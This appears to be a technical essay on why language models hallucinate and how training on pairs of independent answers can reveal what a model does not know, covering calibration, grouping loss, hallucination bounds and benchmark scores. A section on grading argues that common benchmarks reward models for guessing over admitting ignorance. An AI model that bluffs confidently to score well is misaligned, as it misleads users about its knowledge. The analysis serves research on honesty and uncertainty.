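# Training language models to flag what they do not know by predicting pairs of answers

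## Why a model trained to imitate answers makes things up

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a large body of human writing and then use it to produce new writing, including answers to questions. Some of those answers are fluent and specific but false, and researchers call them hallucinations. A model would be much more useful if it could flag the questions it has no good answer to. Its probabilities alone are not enough to identify those questions, because an answer can get a low probability either when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or when the answer is one of many good replies.

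In *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto proposed a way to tell these cases apart. They train a model on two independent answers to each question and measure how much seeing the first answer improves its prediction of the second. A model that already has the knowledge predicts the second answer no better after seeing the first. The method addresses a problem that arises from how language models learn.

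### Imitation and two kinds of uncertainty

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The log-probability of a whole document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a model that gets better at predicting single tokens also gets better at predicting whole answers.

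The people whose writing the model imitates give answer y to question x with some probability p(y|x). These probabilities make up the response distribution. The model assigns its own probability, p̂(y|x), to each answer. Training minimises the average of −log p̂(y|x) over the answers people gave, and that average is lowest when p̂ equals p. Whether an answer is true affects training only by affecting what people wrote. Here, saying that a model "knows" something means that its p̂ matches p on the questions concerned.

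Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the answers themselves. If a hundred mathematicians are asked to say something about a number, they will say many different true things, and even someone who knew the response distribution exactly could not predict which comes next. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge of the response distribution. The training data may not contain the information, or the model may underfit, meaning that it fails to capture a pattern in the data however much data it gets.

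Good probabilities can coexist with a lot of epistemic uncertainty. The standard check on a forecaster is first-order calibration: among all the days with a 30% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 30%. Johnson and colleagues define it with the help of groups, a group being a set of inputs that the model does not tell apart and so gives the same prediction. A model is calibrated if

p̂(y|x) = the average of p(y|X) over all inputs X in the same group as x.

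In their example, a calibrated model may give heads a probability of 50% because the coin is fair, or because it lumps together two coins with opposite biases. In the second case, 50% is right on average but wrong for each coin. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated.

### Digit 5641 of pi

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the request "Tell me about digit 5641 of pi". Suppose the people who wrote the training answers always looked the digit up, then named it half the time ("That is 7") and said whether it was odd or even the other half. (The proportions are made up for the illustration.) The model has seen enough of these answers to learn the phrasing and the proportions, but it has not learned this digit. It therefore treats digit 5641 like thousands of other late digits, among which each of the ten possible values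 comes up about equally often.

The best the model can do is spread its probability evenly across the ten digits. "That is 7" then gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, as does each of the other nine answers. Among answers that name a digit, this even spread has an expected loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. Putting half the probability on one digit and dividing the rest evenly among the other nine raises the expected loss to about 2.67. Putting all of it on one digit makes the loss infinite the first time another digit turns up.

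These probabilities pass the calibration check. Of 1,000 questions in the group, about 100 have 7 as the right digit, and people answer "That is 7" to half of those, or 5% of the total. But the model produces an answer by drawing from its distribution. Half of its answers name a digit, and 90% of those are false, while the rest say odd or even and are false half the time. As a result, about 70% of this calibrated model's answers about late digits of pi are false.

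A model that imitates the answers well also never outputs "I don't know". The people who wrote the answers looked everything up and never needed to say it, so the phrase has a probability of zero in the response distribution.

A second model has learned that the digit is 7. If people have ten equally common ways of saying that a digit is odd, this model gives each of them a probability of 0.05. The first model, which had not learned the digit, gave the same probability to "That is 7", but all ten of these answers are true.

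Johnson and colleagues define a statistical hallucination as an answer that the imitated people would never give, so that p(y|x) = 0. "That is 4" is one if the digit is 7. Because the definition depends on what those people would do, it also covers an unsafe action or an arithmetic slip that they would never make. It does not cover a popular myth: if one writer in fifty believes the myth, its true probability is 0.02, and a model that repeats it is imitating correctly. When Johnson and colleagues trained a small model on the pi task, its guesses about digit 2506, which it had not learned, included that the digit was six and that it was spelled S E V E N.

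### Facts that appear once

The digits of pi follow from a rule, so in principle a model could learn to compute them. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, looked at facts that follow from no rule at all. Their running example is a sentence reporting that one Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. No quantity of other people's lunches settles whether it is true. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, and contrast them with systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, where they see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate. (A model that fails to learn the rule for pi underfits, and its users get false digits all the same.)

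Their result ties the hallucination rate to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. It relies on an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, which uses the items seen once to gauge how much remains unseen. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birth notices, and 200 of them concern a person who appears nowhere else in the pile. Then about 20% of future notices will concern people who are not in the pile.

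From there the argument is short. New arbitrary facts keep turning up in human writing at roughly this rate, and a calibrated model has to leave room for them, so it places about that much probability on statements it never saw. It has no means of telling the true ones among these from the false ones. For every true statement about a lunch there are vastly more false ones, so almost all of the probability set aside lands on falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of training sets,

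hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a large n and a rich supply of possible falsehoods, the last two terms nearly vanish. If half of all posts about lunch report something found nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it mentions. Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound cannot go much higher, since a nearly calibrated model can get by with an error rate close to the share of facts seen once.

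Perhaps surprisingly, the same formula does not explain invented references, probably the best-known kind of hallucination. The title of a published article tends to appear in several places, such as the author's web page and indexes, so few titles appear only once and the bound is close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of invented references.

The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact, the training data contain no falsehoods, documents are independent draws from a world that does not change, and the model writes without a prompt. Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier, and Kalai and Vempala expect more hallucination in messier conditions. The assumption they consider most important is regularity, which means that after training, no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than any other. Regularity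 fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, because a model can learn the habit and correctly guess what they ate on a day missing from its training data.

*Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that its hallucination rate is close to the share of unseen facts. It also points out that a version of the bound with weaker regularity assumptions becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

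Testing the bound on a commercial model is hard because calibration in this theorem applies to facts, not tokens. Each fact can be phrased in an enormous number of ways, and the test would require adding up the model's probability over all of them. Experiments therefore tend to use artificial data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to treat the bound as an equation and estimate its coefficients. The coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they kept only the qualitative relation. That relation does seem to hold. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that in their simulations, changing the novelty of the training set changed hallucination as the theory predicts. The bound can help identify which kinds of fact a model is at risk of making up, but it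 can't give a percentage for any particular product.

### Telling valid answers from invalid ones

Two years later Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, recovered this result as a special case of a broader one. Their starting point is that producing only valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each one. Any language model can sit this test. One simply labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Call the share of wrong labels err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") and the share of errors in the model's own writing err. Then

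err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

with |V| the number of valid statements. For birthdays the second term is small, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one.

The last term, δ, measures a limited form of miscalibration: the difference between how often the model assigns a probability above the threshold to its own output and how often it does so to genuine text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If the two frequencies differed, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a single constant and rescaling would lower the loss. Training looks for such improvements, so it should already have found this one. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which seems safe for large models.

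Treating generation as a classification problem also helps explain errors caused by underfitting, where the model fits the pattern poorly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" both end in "out of", so a trigram model cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". It must err at least half the time, whatever the size of its training set. A more recent example is DeepSeek-V3, which answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, a lack of data does not explain V3's errors.

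For arbitrary facts they also allow for questions and for "I don't know" as an answer. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and people either give it or say that they don't know. With probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/(number of wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them whose question gets a real answer exactly once in the data. Kalai and colleagues put this informally: if 20% of birthday facts appear once, expect false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The small print matters more than that suggests. With a million examples and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is just under 8%. It takes a hundred million to bring it to 18%.

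### Whether abstaining escapes the bound

A program can avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to every question. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and describe a slightly more useful program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It declines any question it can't answer with those. They call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and Vempala had warned in 2023 against reading their paper's title as a claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

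The reply is correct, but allowing a model to abstain is not enough to prevent false answers, because the last theorem already covers models that can abstain. Suppose that people asked for a birthday give the date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" 10% of the time, and that the model has never seen the date for one question in five. On those questions, a calibrated model says "I don't know" 10% of the time, because people did, and spreads the remaining 90% over 365 dates, so nearly 18% of all its answers are false.

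If we alter the model so that it always declines those questions, the errors disappear. But its output then contains "I don't know" far more often than the human answers do, and δ rises from zero to 0.18, which is just enough to cancel the bound. The altered model no longer imitates the people faithfully. Avoiding the errors required this, because a person's "I don't know" reflects a gap in that person's knowledge and carries no information about gaps in the model's.

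Some evidence suggests that developers already make this trade. Both papers reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, where the model's probabilities matched its success rate closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala take this as a sign that later training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration, although a multiple-choice exam tests a different sort of calibration from the one in their theorem.

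None of this tells a developer which questions are the one in five.

### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it helpful and accurate, and this stage could in principle teach it to decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under that rule, a blind guess at digit 5641 earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so a model tuned for high scores should guess every time. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth, WildBench, gave at best partial credit for "I don't know".

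Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the guess about pi has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. (For t = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, but the paper prints 2.) The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that grading causes models to bluff is less so, because Kalai and colleagues do not retrain a model under different grading to see whether it bluffs less. They do report asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

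At least one prominent benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), penalizes wrong answers. It tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics. Its index runs from −100 to 100 and amounts to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By autumn 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to *All evaluations*, the standings page of Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark.

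That is a large improvement in under a year, but the index combines knowledge with restraint. The hallucination rate measures restraint separately. It is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not get right. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on the index, with a score of 20. Subtracting that score from the accuracy gives 37% wrong answers, which leaves 6% abstentions. The hallucination rate is therefore 37 out of 43, or 86%, which matches the figure reported by CometAPI, a vendor's site. CometAPI gives a rate of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, which had lower accuracy but ranked higher on the index because it declined far more often.

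AI labs publish comparable counts in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One such count comes from 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult factual questions that models answer without web search. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial walkthrough of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 60.1% of these questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong.

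| Model (2026) | Test | Right | Wrong | Declined or unsure | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AA-Omniscience | about 46% | about 20% | about 35% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 68% |

Some of these entries come from the publishers and the rest were calculated from rounded figures, so a difference of one percentage point means little. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the autumn list, but when it did not have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about two times in three. Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5, gives more right and more wrong answers, and has a slightly lower net score.

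A low hallucination rate alone is not enough to recommend a model, because a model that knows very little can reach one by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong. In a slightly earlier edition of the standings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as the best on this measure, with a rate of 1%.

All of these tests compare a model's answer with a reference answer. They do not measure p(y|x), so they do not count statistical hallucinations in the strict sense. They also cannot test the two bounds, because the models have had substantial training after pretraining.

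### Taking one's own guess as evidence

So far we have considered each false answer on its own, but models usually keep writing, and what they write next depends on what they have already written. The DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes what goes wrong when a model imitates experts who had information the model lacks, and calls it self-delusion.

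The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of these choices, which leave out what the expert knew. The model predicts well. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right, because the opened box always held the prize in the records.

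Then the model has to choose for itself. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and adds this choice to its history. By the same reasoning as before, it now predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, although the true chance is still 1/2. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize's location because the location caused that choice, but the location had no effect on the model's choice. In the notation of causal inference, the model uses P(prize | box 1) when it should use P(prize | do(box 1)), where "do" marks an action forced from outside.

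An imitator can still have this problem when it acts and observes the results. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the play as an expert's, the play multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by 6, and the missing payout divides them by 3, so the odds double after a loss. In one simulated run, machine 1 was the best, but the imitator played machine 3 nineteen times out of twenty and won five times. When Ortega and colleagues had the imitator disregard its own plays as evidence and learn only from the payouts, it drifted towards machine 1 in all three of the runs they printed.

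For a language model, the "actions" are the words it has produced. The report opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it has tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer next asks. Likewise, in the pi example, once the model has written "That is 7", it continues as if the 7 came from someone who had looked the digit up, and it may add with full confidence that the digit is odd and prime. The 7 was a guess with a one in ten chance of being right, but the model gives nearly all the probability to the later statements because in the training data they always agreed with the first.

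Ortega and colleagues say the effect is negligible if the context already reveals what the expert knew. It is serious when the context reveals little of this and the model cannot find out more. Their solution is to let the model act during training and have the expert show what the right action would have been at each point. This requires an available expert, and they describe learning the same thing from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

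In the terms used earlier, the hidden knowledge is whatever separates the inputs within one group. Johnson and colleagues later tested their method on a small navigation task of this kind. The imitator's inference would have been sound if the answer it was given had come from someone with the hidden knowledge. Training on pairs provides such answers.

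## Why one answer per question cannot show what a model does not know

A model's training loss does not reveal the gaps in its knowledge, and two collections of coins show why. In the first, every coin is fair. In the second, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the model cannot tell the two kinds apart. Someone tosses each coin once, and the model learns from the results to predict the tosses of new coins.

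In both collections, heads come up half the time, and one coin's toss carries no information about another's. Both sets of records are therefore long runs of independent 50:50 results, so the best prediction for a new coin from either collection is 50%, and that prediction is calibrated. Whichever side comes up, its squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 and its log loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

But no further information would improve the model's predictions for the fair coins, while its predictions for the others could be much better. Someone who could recognise the two kinds of biased coin would predict 90% or 10% for them, reducing the average squared error to 0.09 and the log loss to 0.325. The model's loss does not show that this improvement is possible, and it still would not with a million more coins tossed once each. The late digits of pi are a similar case.

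### The grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study this hidden error under the name of grouping loss. They use a known result that splits a model's expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The calibration loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the average true probability in each group. The grouping loss measures how widely the true probabilities scatter around that average, and the irreducible loss comes from aleatoric uncertainty. With squared error, the grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities within a group. The biased coins' probabilities are all 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so their grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16.

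| Coins | Loss | Calibration | Grouping | Irreducible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | squared error | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | squared error | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| All fair | log loss | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | log loss | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |

(Perez-Lebel and colleagues add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the first two rows.)

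Training shows the total and a calibration check measures the first part, but neither separates the other two. Good accuracy doesn't rule out a large grouping loss. If the model only has to decide whether each case's probability is above or below 50%, it can make every decision correctly and still be far off on the probabilities.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They take all the inputs to which the model gives the same probability, such as 70%, split them by some visible feature, and compare how often the outcome occurs in each part. If it occurs 60% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, the grouping loss is at least 0.1² = 0.01. They report finding grouping loss this way in existing vision and language models, notably on data that differed from the training data.

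But the method gives only a lower bound. It misses any variation within each part, so a result near zero can mean either that the model has little left to learn or that the split was poor. For the biased coins, a split by a feature unrelated to the bias would detect none of the variation in bias. Someone deciding whether to trust a model needs an upper bound, which is much harder to get.

### Barber's impossibility result

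Instead of the exact probability, we could perhaps ask for a range that contains it. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers procedures that take many inputs, each with one yes-or-no result, and return an interval for the probability of "yes" at a new input. The interval must contain the true probability at least, say, 90% of the time, averaged over new inputs, whatever process produced the data.

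Barber proved that such an interval must also contain the result itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The theorem applies when each individual input has zero probability, so inputs practically never repeat.

A third collection of coins helps to explain why. Half of them have two heads and half have two tails, so each coin's true probability of heads is 1 or 0 and equals the result of its toss. A procedure that works for this collection must return intervals that contain the result 90% of the time. Fair coins tossed once each produce the same kind of record, so the procedure must do the same for them, even though a narrow interval around 0.5 would be correct.

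Barber also worked out how long the intervals have to be. If the true probability is 0.5 everywhere, a valid 90% interval has an average length of at least 0.9. You can achieve this average without looking at any data by returning the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval the tenth time. The minimum falls to 0.5 if every true probability is 0.1 or 0.9, and to 0.05 if every one is 0.01 or 0.99, so short intervals are possible only where the result is nearly certain. None of these minimums depends on the number of training examples.

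Despite this result, a procedure can still be calibrated without assumptions about the data, and it can return a set of labels that contains the right one 90% of the time (for a fair coin, that set will usually be "heads or tails"). It can also give short intervals for the probability if we assume that it varies smoothly across inputs or follows a formula with a few unknown constants. The theorem concerns data with one result per input, so it doesn't apply to the pairs that Johnson and colleagues collect.

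### What the standard estimators assume

When each input has only one observed outcome, a method has to use information from other inputs. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) describes the usual solution as a regularity assumption, which treats outcomes at nearby inputs as evidence about this one. Nearest-neighbour methods make this assumption explicit, but three popular ways of estimating epistemic uncertainty rest on less obvious assumptions.

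An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of the networks' predictions, and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is their variance. This assumes that the networks' predictions will differ wherever they are wrong. That is plausible where data are scarce, because each network fills gaps in the data differently, but it fails when all the networks share a limitation. In the coin example, every network predicts 50%, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero for both collections.

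A Gaussian process starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the curves that the true function might follow. A formula sets how strongly the curve's heights at two inputs are correlated, and its length scale determines how quickly that correlation fades with distance. Bayes' rule then makes curves that fit the data more probable, and the remaining spread among the curves is the epistemic uncertainty. For yes-or-no results, a further function converts the curve's height into a probability between 0 and 1. Bayesian neural networks do something similar with a prior over the network's weights. The method relies on the true function being a plausible draw from the prior.

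Evidential deep learning uses a single network that outputs a distribution over probabilities. For two outcomes, the network produces two positive numbers, a and b, which define a beta distribution. The predicted probability is p̂ = a/(a + b), and the epistemic uncertainty is the distribution's variance, p̂(1 − p̂)/(a + b + 1). With a = b = 1, every probability is equally likely, so the prediction is 50% and the variance is 0.083. With a = b = 50, the prediction is still 50%, but the variance is only 0.0025. Training combines an ordinary loss, averaged over the distribution, with a penalty that pulls the distribution towards the flat one. The method relies on this combined loss leading the network to output large numbers where it has good evidence and small ones elsewhere.

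### A curve that is hard to fit

Johnson and colleagues tested all three on a problem small enough to plot. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and the label is 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 follows two superimposed waves in x. One is slow everywhere, while the other completes a cycle in about 0.05 units of x near x = 0 and slows down further out. The faster wave moves the probability by up to 0.29 in either direction, so a model that averaged it away would typically misestimate the probability by about 0.2.

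The training set had 25,000 sampled inputs with two labels each. Every method trained on all 50,000 labels, but the standard ones treated the two labels of an input as separate examples. The difficult region near 0 had plenty of data, with roughly 500 inputs in each fast cycle, so a model that misses the wave there is underfitting.

The ensemble of eight networks and the Gaussian process both failed to match the true curve near x = 0 but reported low uncertainty there. The evidential network reported high uncertainty near x = 2, where it fitted the curve well. A network of the same design as the ensemble's members, trained on pairs of labels, also underfitted near x = 0, but its reported uncertainty matched the true squared error. All the methods were close to calibrated in the ordinary sense, so a calibration chart would not have shown which of them to trust.

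I read the experiment as proof that this failure can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. Johnson and colleagues designed the curve to be hard to fit, and they chose the Gaussian process's length scale, 0.15, to bring out the problem. That is about three times the length of a fast cycle, so the prior treated the true curve as very unlikely. Of the length scales they tried, 0.05 fitted the data best by a standard Bayesian measure, and a careful user might have found it, although that version was imperfect too. But all the length scales scored about the same on this measure, and Johnson and colleagues point out that yes-or-no labels like these could plausibly have come from any of the priors. The results were similar for a second curve, made of randomly chosen straight segments, where the ensemble and the Gaussian process were again overconfident around 0.

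### Why the loss does not reward honest uncertainty

The evidential network's problem has a more general cause. Bengs and colleagues studied models trained to output a distribution over probabilities by minimising a loss on observed outcomes. To compute the simplest such loss, one draws probabilities from the model's distribution, scores each against the observed outcome, and averages the scores.

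With squared error, this average equals the squared error of the distribution's mean plus the distribution's variance, so any spread increases the loss. For the collection of biased coins, an honest report would put half its weight on 90% and half on 10%, for an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. A report of complete certainty that each coin is fair has an expected loss of only 0.25. Bengs and colleagues show that a report of complete certainty also minimizes log loss and any other convex loss, however small the sample. After seven heads in ten tosses of one coin, for example, the report with the lowest loss is complete certainty that the probability of heads is exactly 0.7.

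Developers add the penalty to prevent this. But then the amount of uncertainty in the best report depends on the penalty's weight, λ, and the true probability. If we use log loss and penalise the distance from a flat distribution on every example, the best report for a coin is the belief that a Bayesian with a flat prior would hold after 1/λ tosses, no matter how many tosses the model has seen. With λ = 1, a model that has learned from a million tosses that a coin is fair scores best by reporting 50% with a standard deviation of 0.25, although the correct standard deviation is practically zero. With λ = 0.1, the reported standard deviation is 0.14.

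Evidential losses differ from this one in detail, but Johnson and colleagues attribute the excess uncertainty near x = 2 to the same bias. Trying other values of λ on their curve changed the size of the reported uncertainty a lot, but no value made it single out the region the network had failed to fit.

The simulations in the 2022 paper are weaker evidence than its argument. They measure reported uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 (a flat distribution). After ten tosses of a fair coin, the uncertainty was 0 with λ = 0.00001 and 7.4 with λ = 0.1, which shows how much the result depends on an arbitrary setting. But with λ = 0.1, the uncertainty fell to 1.6 after 100,000 tosses. It would not have fallen like this if the penalty applied to every example. The published numbers fit a penalty applied once to the whole set of tosses.

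Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss that compares a reported distribution with a single outcome makes it best to report honestly. The coins show that no such loss can always make the honest report the single best one. Suppose one forecaster believes that all the coins are fair, and another believes that half land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. Both expect heads half the time, and a report's expected loss depends only on how likely each outcome is, so they expect the same loss from any given report. If the first forecaster's honest report is the single best one for her, it is also the best one for the second forecaster, who would have to lie to make it.

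The paper's own theorem makes the stronger claim that, under either of two sets of conditions on the loss, an honest report can't be guaranteed even to tie for best. This seems too strong as stated. The squared error of the distribution's mean meets the first set of conditions, and an honest report minimises it. But so does every other report with the same mean, so this loss doesn't reward a model for getting the distribution's spread right. Bengs and colleagues also acknowledge that their two sets of conditions don't cover every possible loss.

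They say the difficulty arises because a distribution over probabilities should be compared with observed probabilities, but the data contain only outcomes. They conclude that learning about one's own ignorance seems to be "necessarily Bayesian" and to require a prior. Their proof covers losses that score one outcome at a time, so it does not apply to a loss that scores two answers to the same question together.

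### The case for Bayesian methods

That conclusion is also the best defence of the Bayesian approach. A Bayesian who knows how the second collection was made will correctly report, without a second toss, that any new coin has a 50% chance of heads with a variance of 0.16. The prior also keeps proper Bayesian inference from becoming falsely certain, as the averaged losses do. Bayesian inference applies the prior once to the whole data set, so the prior's influence fades as data accumulate.

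A defender can add that Barber's requirement is extreme, because the intervals must work for every conceivable process, including ones in which almost identical inputs have unrelated probabilities. Few people believe the world is like that, and under a correct smoothness assumption the intervals shrink as the data grow. Any model that generalises to new questions already depends on some such assumption. Single answers are also abundant, whereas a second independent answer to each question costs money.

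I find this persuasive where someone can write down a prior they have good reason to believe. But suppose a Bayesian has no such reason and treats the two collections of coins as equally likely. Any record of one toss per coin has the same probability under both, so after a million coins the odds are still even and the reported variance is still 0.08. The correct value is 0 if the coins are fair and 0.16 if they are biased. The estimate is right on average across worlds that match the prior, but in either case it comes entirely from the prior.

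The problem is worse if the prior excludes the true curve, because more data then narrow the distribution around the best of the wrong curves, as happened to the Gaussian process near 0. To avoid this with a language model, the prior would have to cover how people answer every kind of question, and the model would have to be flexible enough to follow any pattern in those answers. Johnson and colleagues expect even the largest models to underfit on some inputs, and a Bayesian estimate can be confidently wrong on those inputs.

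## What a second answer to the same question reveals

Johnson and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a student willing to cheat in an exam. Peeking at someone else's paper can improve her guess if she doesn't know the answer to a question, but gains her nothing if she does. A teacher who could measure the improvement would therefore find out how much she didn't know.

This also works for questions with many good answers, because seeing an answer raises its probability if that probability was low from ignorance, but not if it was low only because there are many ways to answer. The model that has not learned digit 5641 of pi gives "That is 7" a probability of 0.05. Once it has seen one person answer "That is 7", it should raise that probability to 0.5, because people name the digit half the time, and it should lower "That is 4" from 0.05 to zero. The model that has learned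 the digit gives each of the ten ways of saying "odd" a probability of 0.05, and seeing one of them leaves all ten at 0.05.

### Reporting the spread as well as the average

A calibrated model reports the average of the true probabilities in each group. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if it also reports correctly how much those probabilities vary around the average. Such a model outputs a probability p̂(y|x) for each answer and a table Σ̂(x) with one entry for each pair of answers, and for some grouping of the inputs,

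p̂(y|x) = the average of p(y|X), and

Σ̂(x)[y, y′] = the covariance of p(y|X) and p(y′|X),

both over all inputs X in the same group as x.

The covariance is positive if the two answers tend to be likely for the same inputs, and negative if one tends to be likely where the other is not. When y and y′ are the same answer, the covariance is the variance of that answer's true probability, which equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. If this variance is zero, the model has the right probability for practically every input in the group. For squared error, the variance is the grouping loss, so a second-order calibrated model gives the grouping loss for each group, while ordinary training data can only give a lower bound on it.

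In 2015, Muralidharan and Najmi used the phrase "second order calibration" for a procedure that adjusts a model's estimates under strong assumptions about the data. Johnson and colleagues use it for a property that a model either has or lacks.

### How pairs give the variance

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model can learn this spread by predicting two answers at once. Suppose two people answer the same question independently. Given the question, one answer carries no information about the other, so the probability of the pair is a product:

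P(y₁, y₂|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x).

The model cannot tell x apart from the other inputs in its group. If it is calibrated at predicting pairs, its probability for a pair is the average of that product over the group:

p̂(y₁, y₂|x) = the average of p(y₁|X) × p(y₂|X).

Summing this over every possible second answer gives the model's probability for the first answer alone. Since the probabilities p(y₂|X) sum to 1 for each input, the result is the average of p(y₁|X). The model is therefore also calibrated for the first answer on its own, and the same argument applies to the second.

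Within the group, however, the two answers are not independent. Both came from the same input, so the first is evidence about which input it was, and a calibrated model has to use that evidence when it predicts the second. Johnson and colleagues measure the dependence with the pair covariance, which is the model's probability for the pair minus what that probability would be if the answers were unrelated:

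pair covariance = p̂(y₁, y₂|x) − p̂(y₁|x) × p̂(y₂|x).

By the two previous steps, this is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of the covariance of p(y₁|X) and p(y₂|X). If y₁ and y₂ are the same answer, the covariance is the variance of p(y₁|X). The derivation requires no assumptions about how the true probabilities vary from input to input, or about why the model fails to tell the inputs apart.

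For a model that has learned the phrasing but not the late digits of pi, the numbers come out like this:

| First answer | Second answer | Probability of the pair | Product of the separate probabilities | Pair covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That is 7" | "That is 7" | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| "That is 7" | "It's odd" | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| "That is 7" | "That is 4" | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 |
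| "It's odd" | "It's odd" | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The last row shows that a larger variance doesn't always mean a riskier guess. "It's odd" is a safer guess than "That is 7", but the model is further from its true probability (0.25 against a typical 0.15) because its average probability is five times as high.

### The coins, tossed twice

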